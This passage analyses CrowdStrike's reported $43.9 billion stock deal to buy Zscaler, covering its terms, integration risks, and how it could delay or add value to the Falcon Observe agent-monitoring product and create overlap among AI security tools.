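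### The Zscaler deal

Twenty days after announcing the Fiddler deal, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler for about $43.9 billion in stock. Zscaler's service checks each connection between a company's users, agents and applications, and can block it. CrowdStrike explained the combination by saying that "the endpoint is where the agent runs" and "the network is where it goes."

Each Zscaler share would become 1.135 CrowdStrike shares. Given the two companies' values, Zscaler's shareholders would own roughly 16% of the combined company. The deal still needs regulatory approval and a shareholder vote, and 24/7 Wall St. called the difficulty of combining the companies a real risk. *'Zscaler was the biggest network asset still for sale'* (Kelly, 2026) reports that analysts think Zscaler may fill the last gap in CrowdStrike's platform, but adds that questions remain for customers.

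The Zscaler deal is more likely to delay Falcon Observe's later development than its release. The first version should need little new engineering. The harder work comes afterwards, when engineers have to match agents' traces with Falcon's other records. If the deal closes during this work, the same engineers may also have to bring in Zscaler's data, which covers more than 750 billion transactions a day.

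CrowdStrike's managers probably knew about this conflict when they agreed to buy Fiddler, because companies rarely negotiate a $43.9 billion purchase in less than three weeks. They may have decided that a separate team could handle Fiddler. The CrowdStrike announcement doesn't explain how the company will divide the work.

Zscaler could also make Fiddler more valuable to CrowdStrike. About 8,000 Zscaler customers don't use CrowdStrike, and after closing, CrowdStrike plans to let them add Falcon products through Flex. If 5% of them bought Falcon Observe at the hypothetical price of $100,000 a year, CrowdStrike would gain $40 million in ARR. Some might want it because Zscaler shows an agent's connections but may not show whether the agent did its job properly.

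Zscaler sells its own AI security tools, which CrowdStrike plans to add to Falcon. CrowdStrike would then have overlapping tools from Pangea, Fiddler and Zscaler, and would have to decide which to keep developing.
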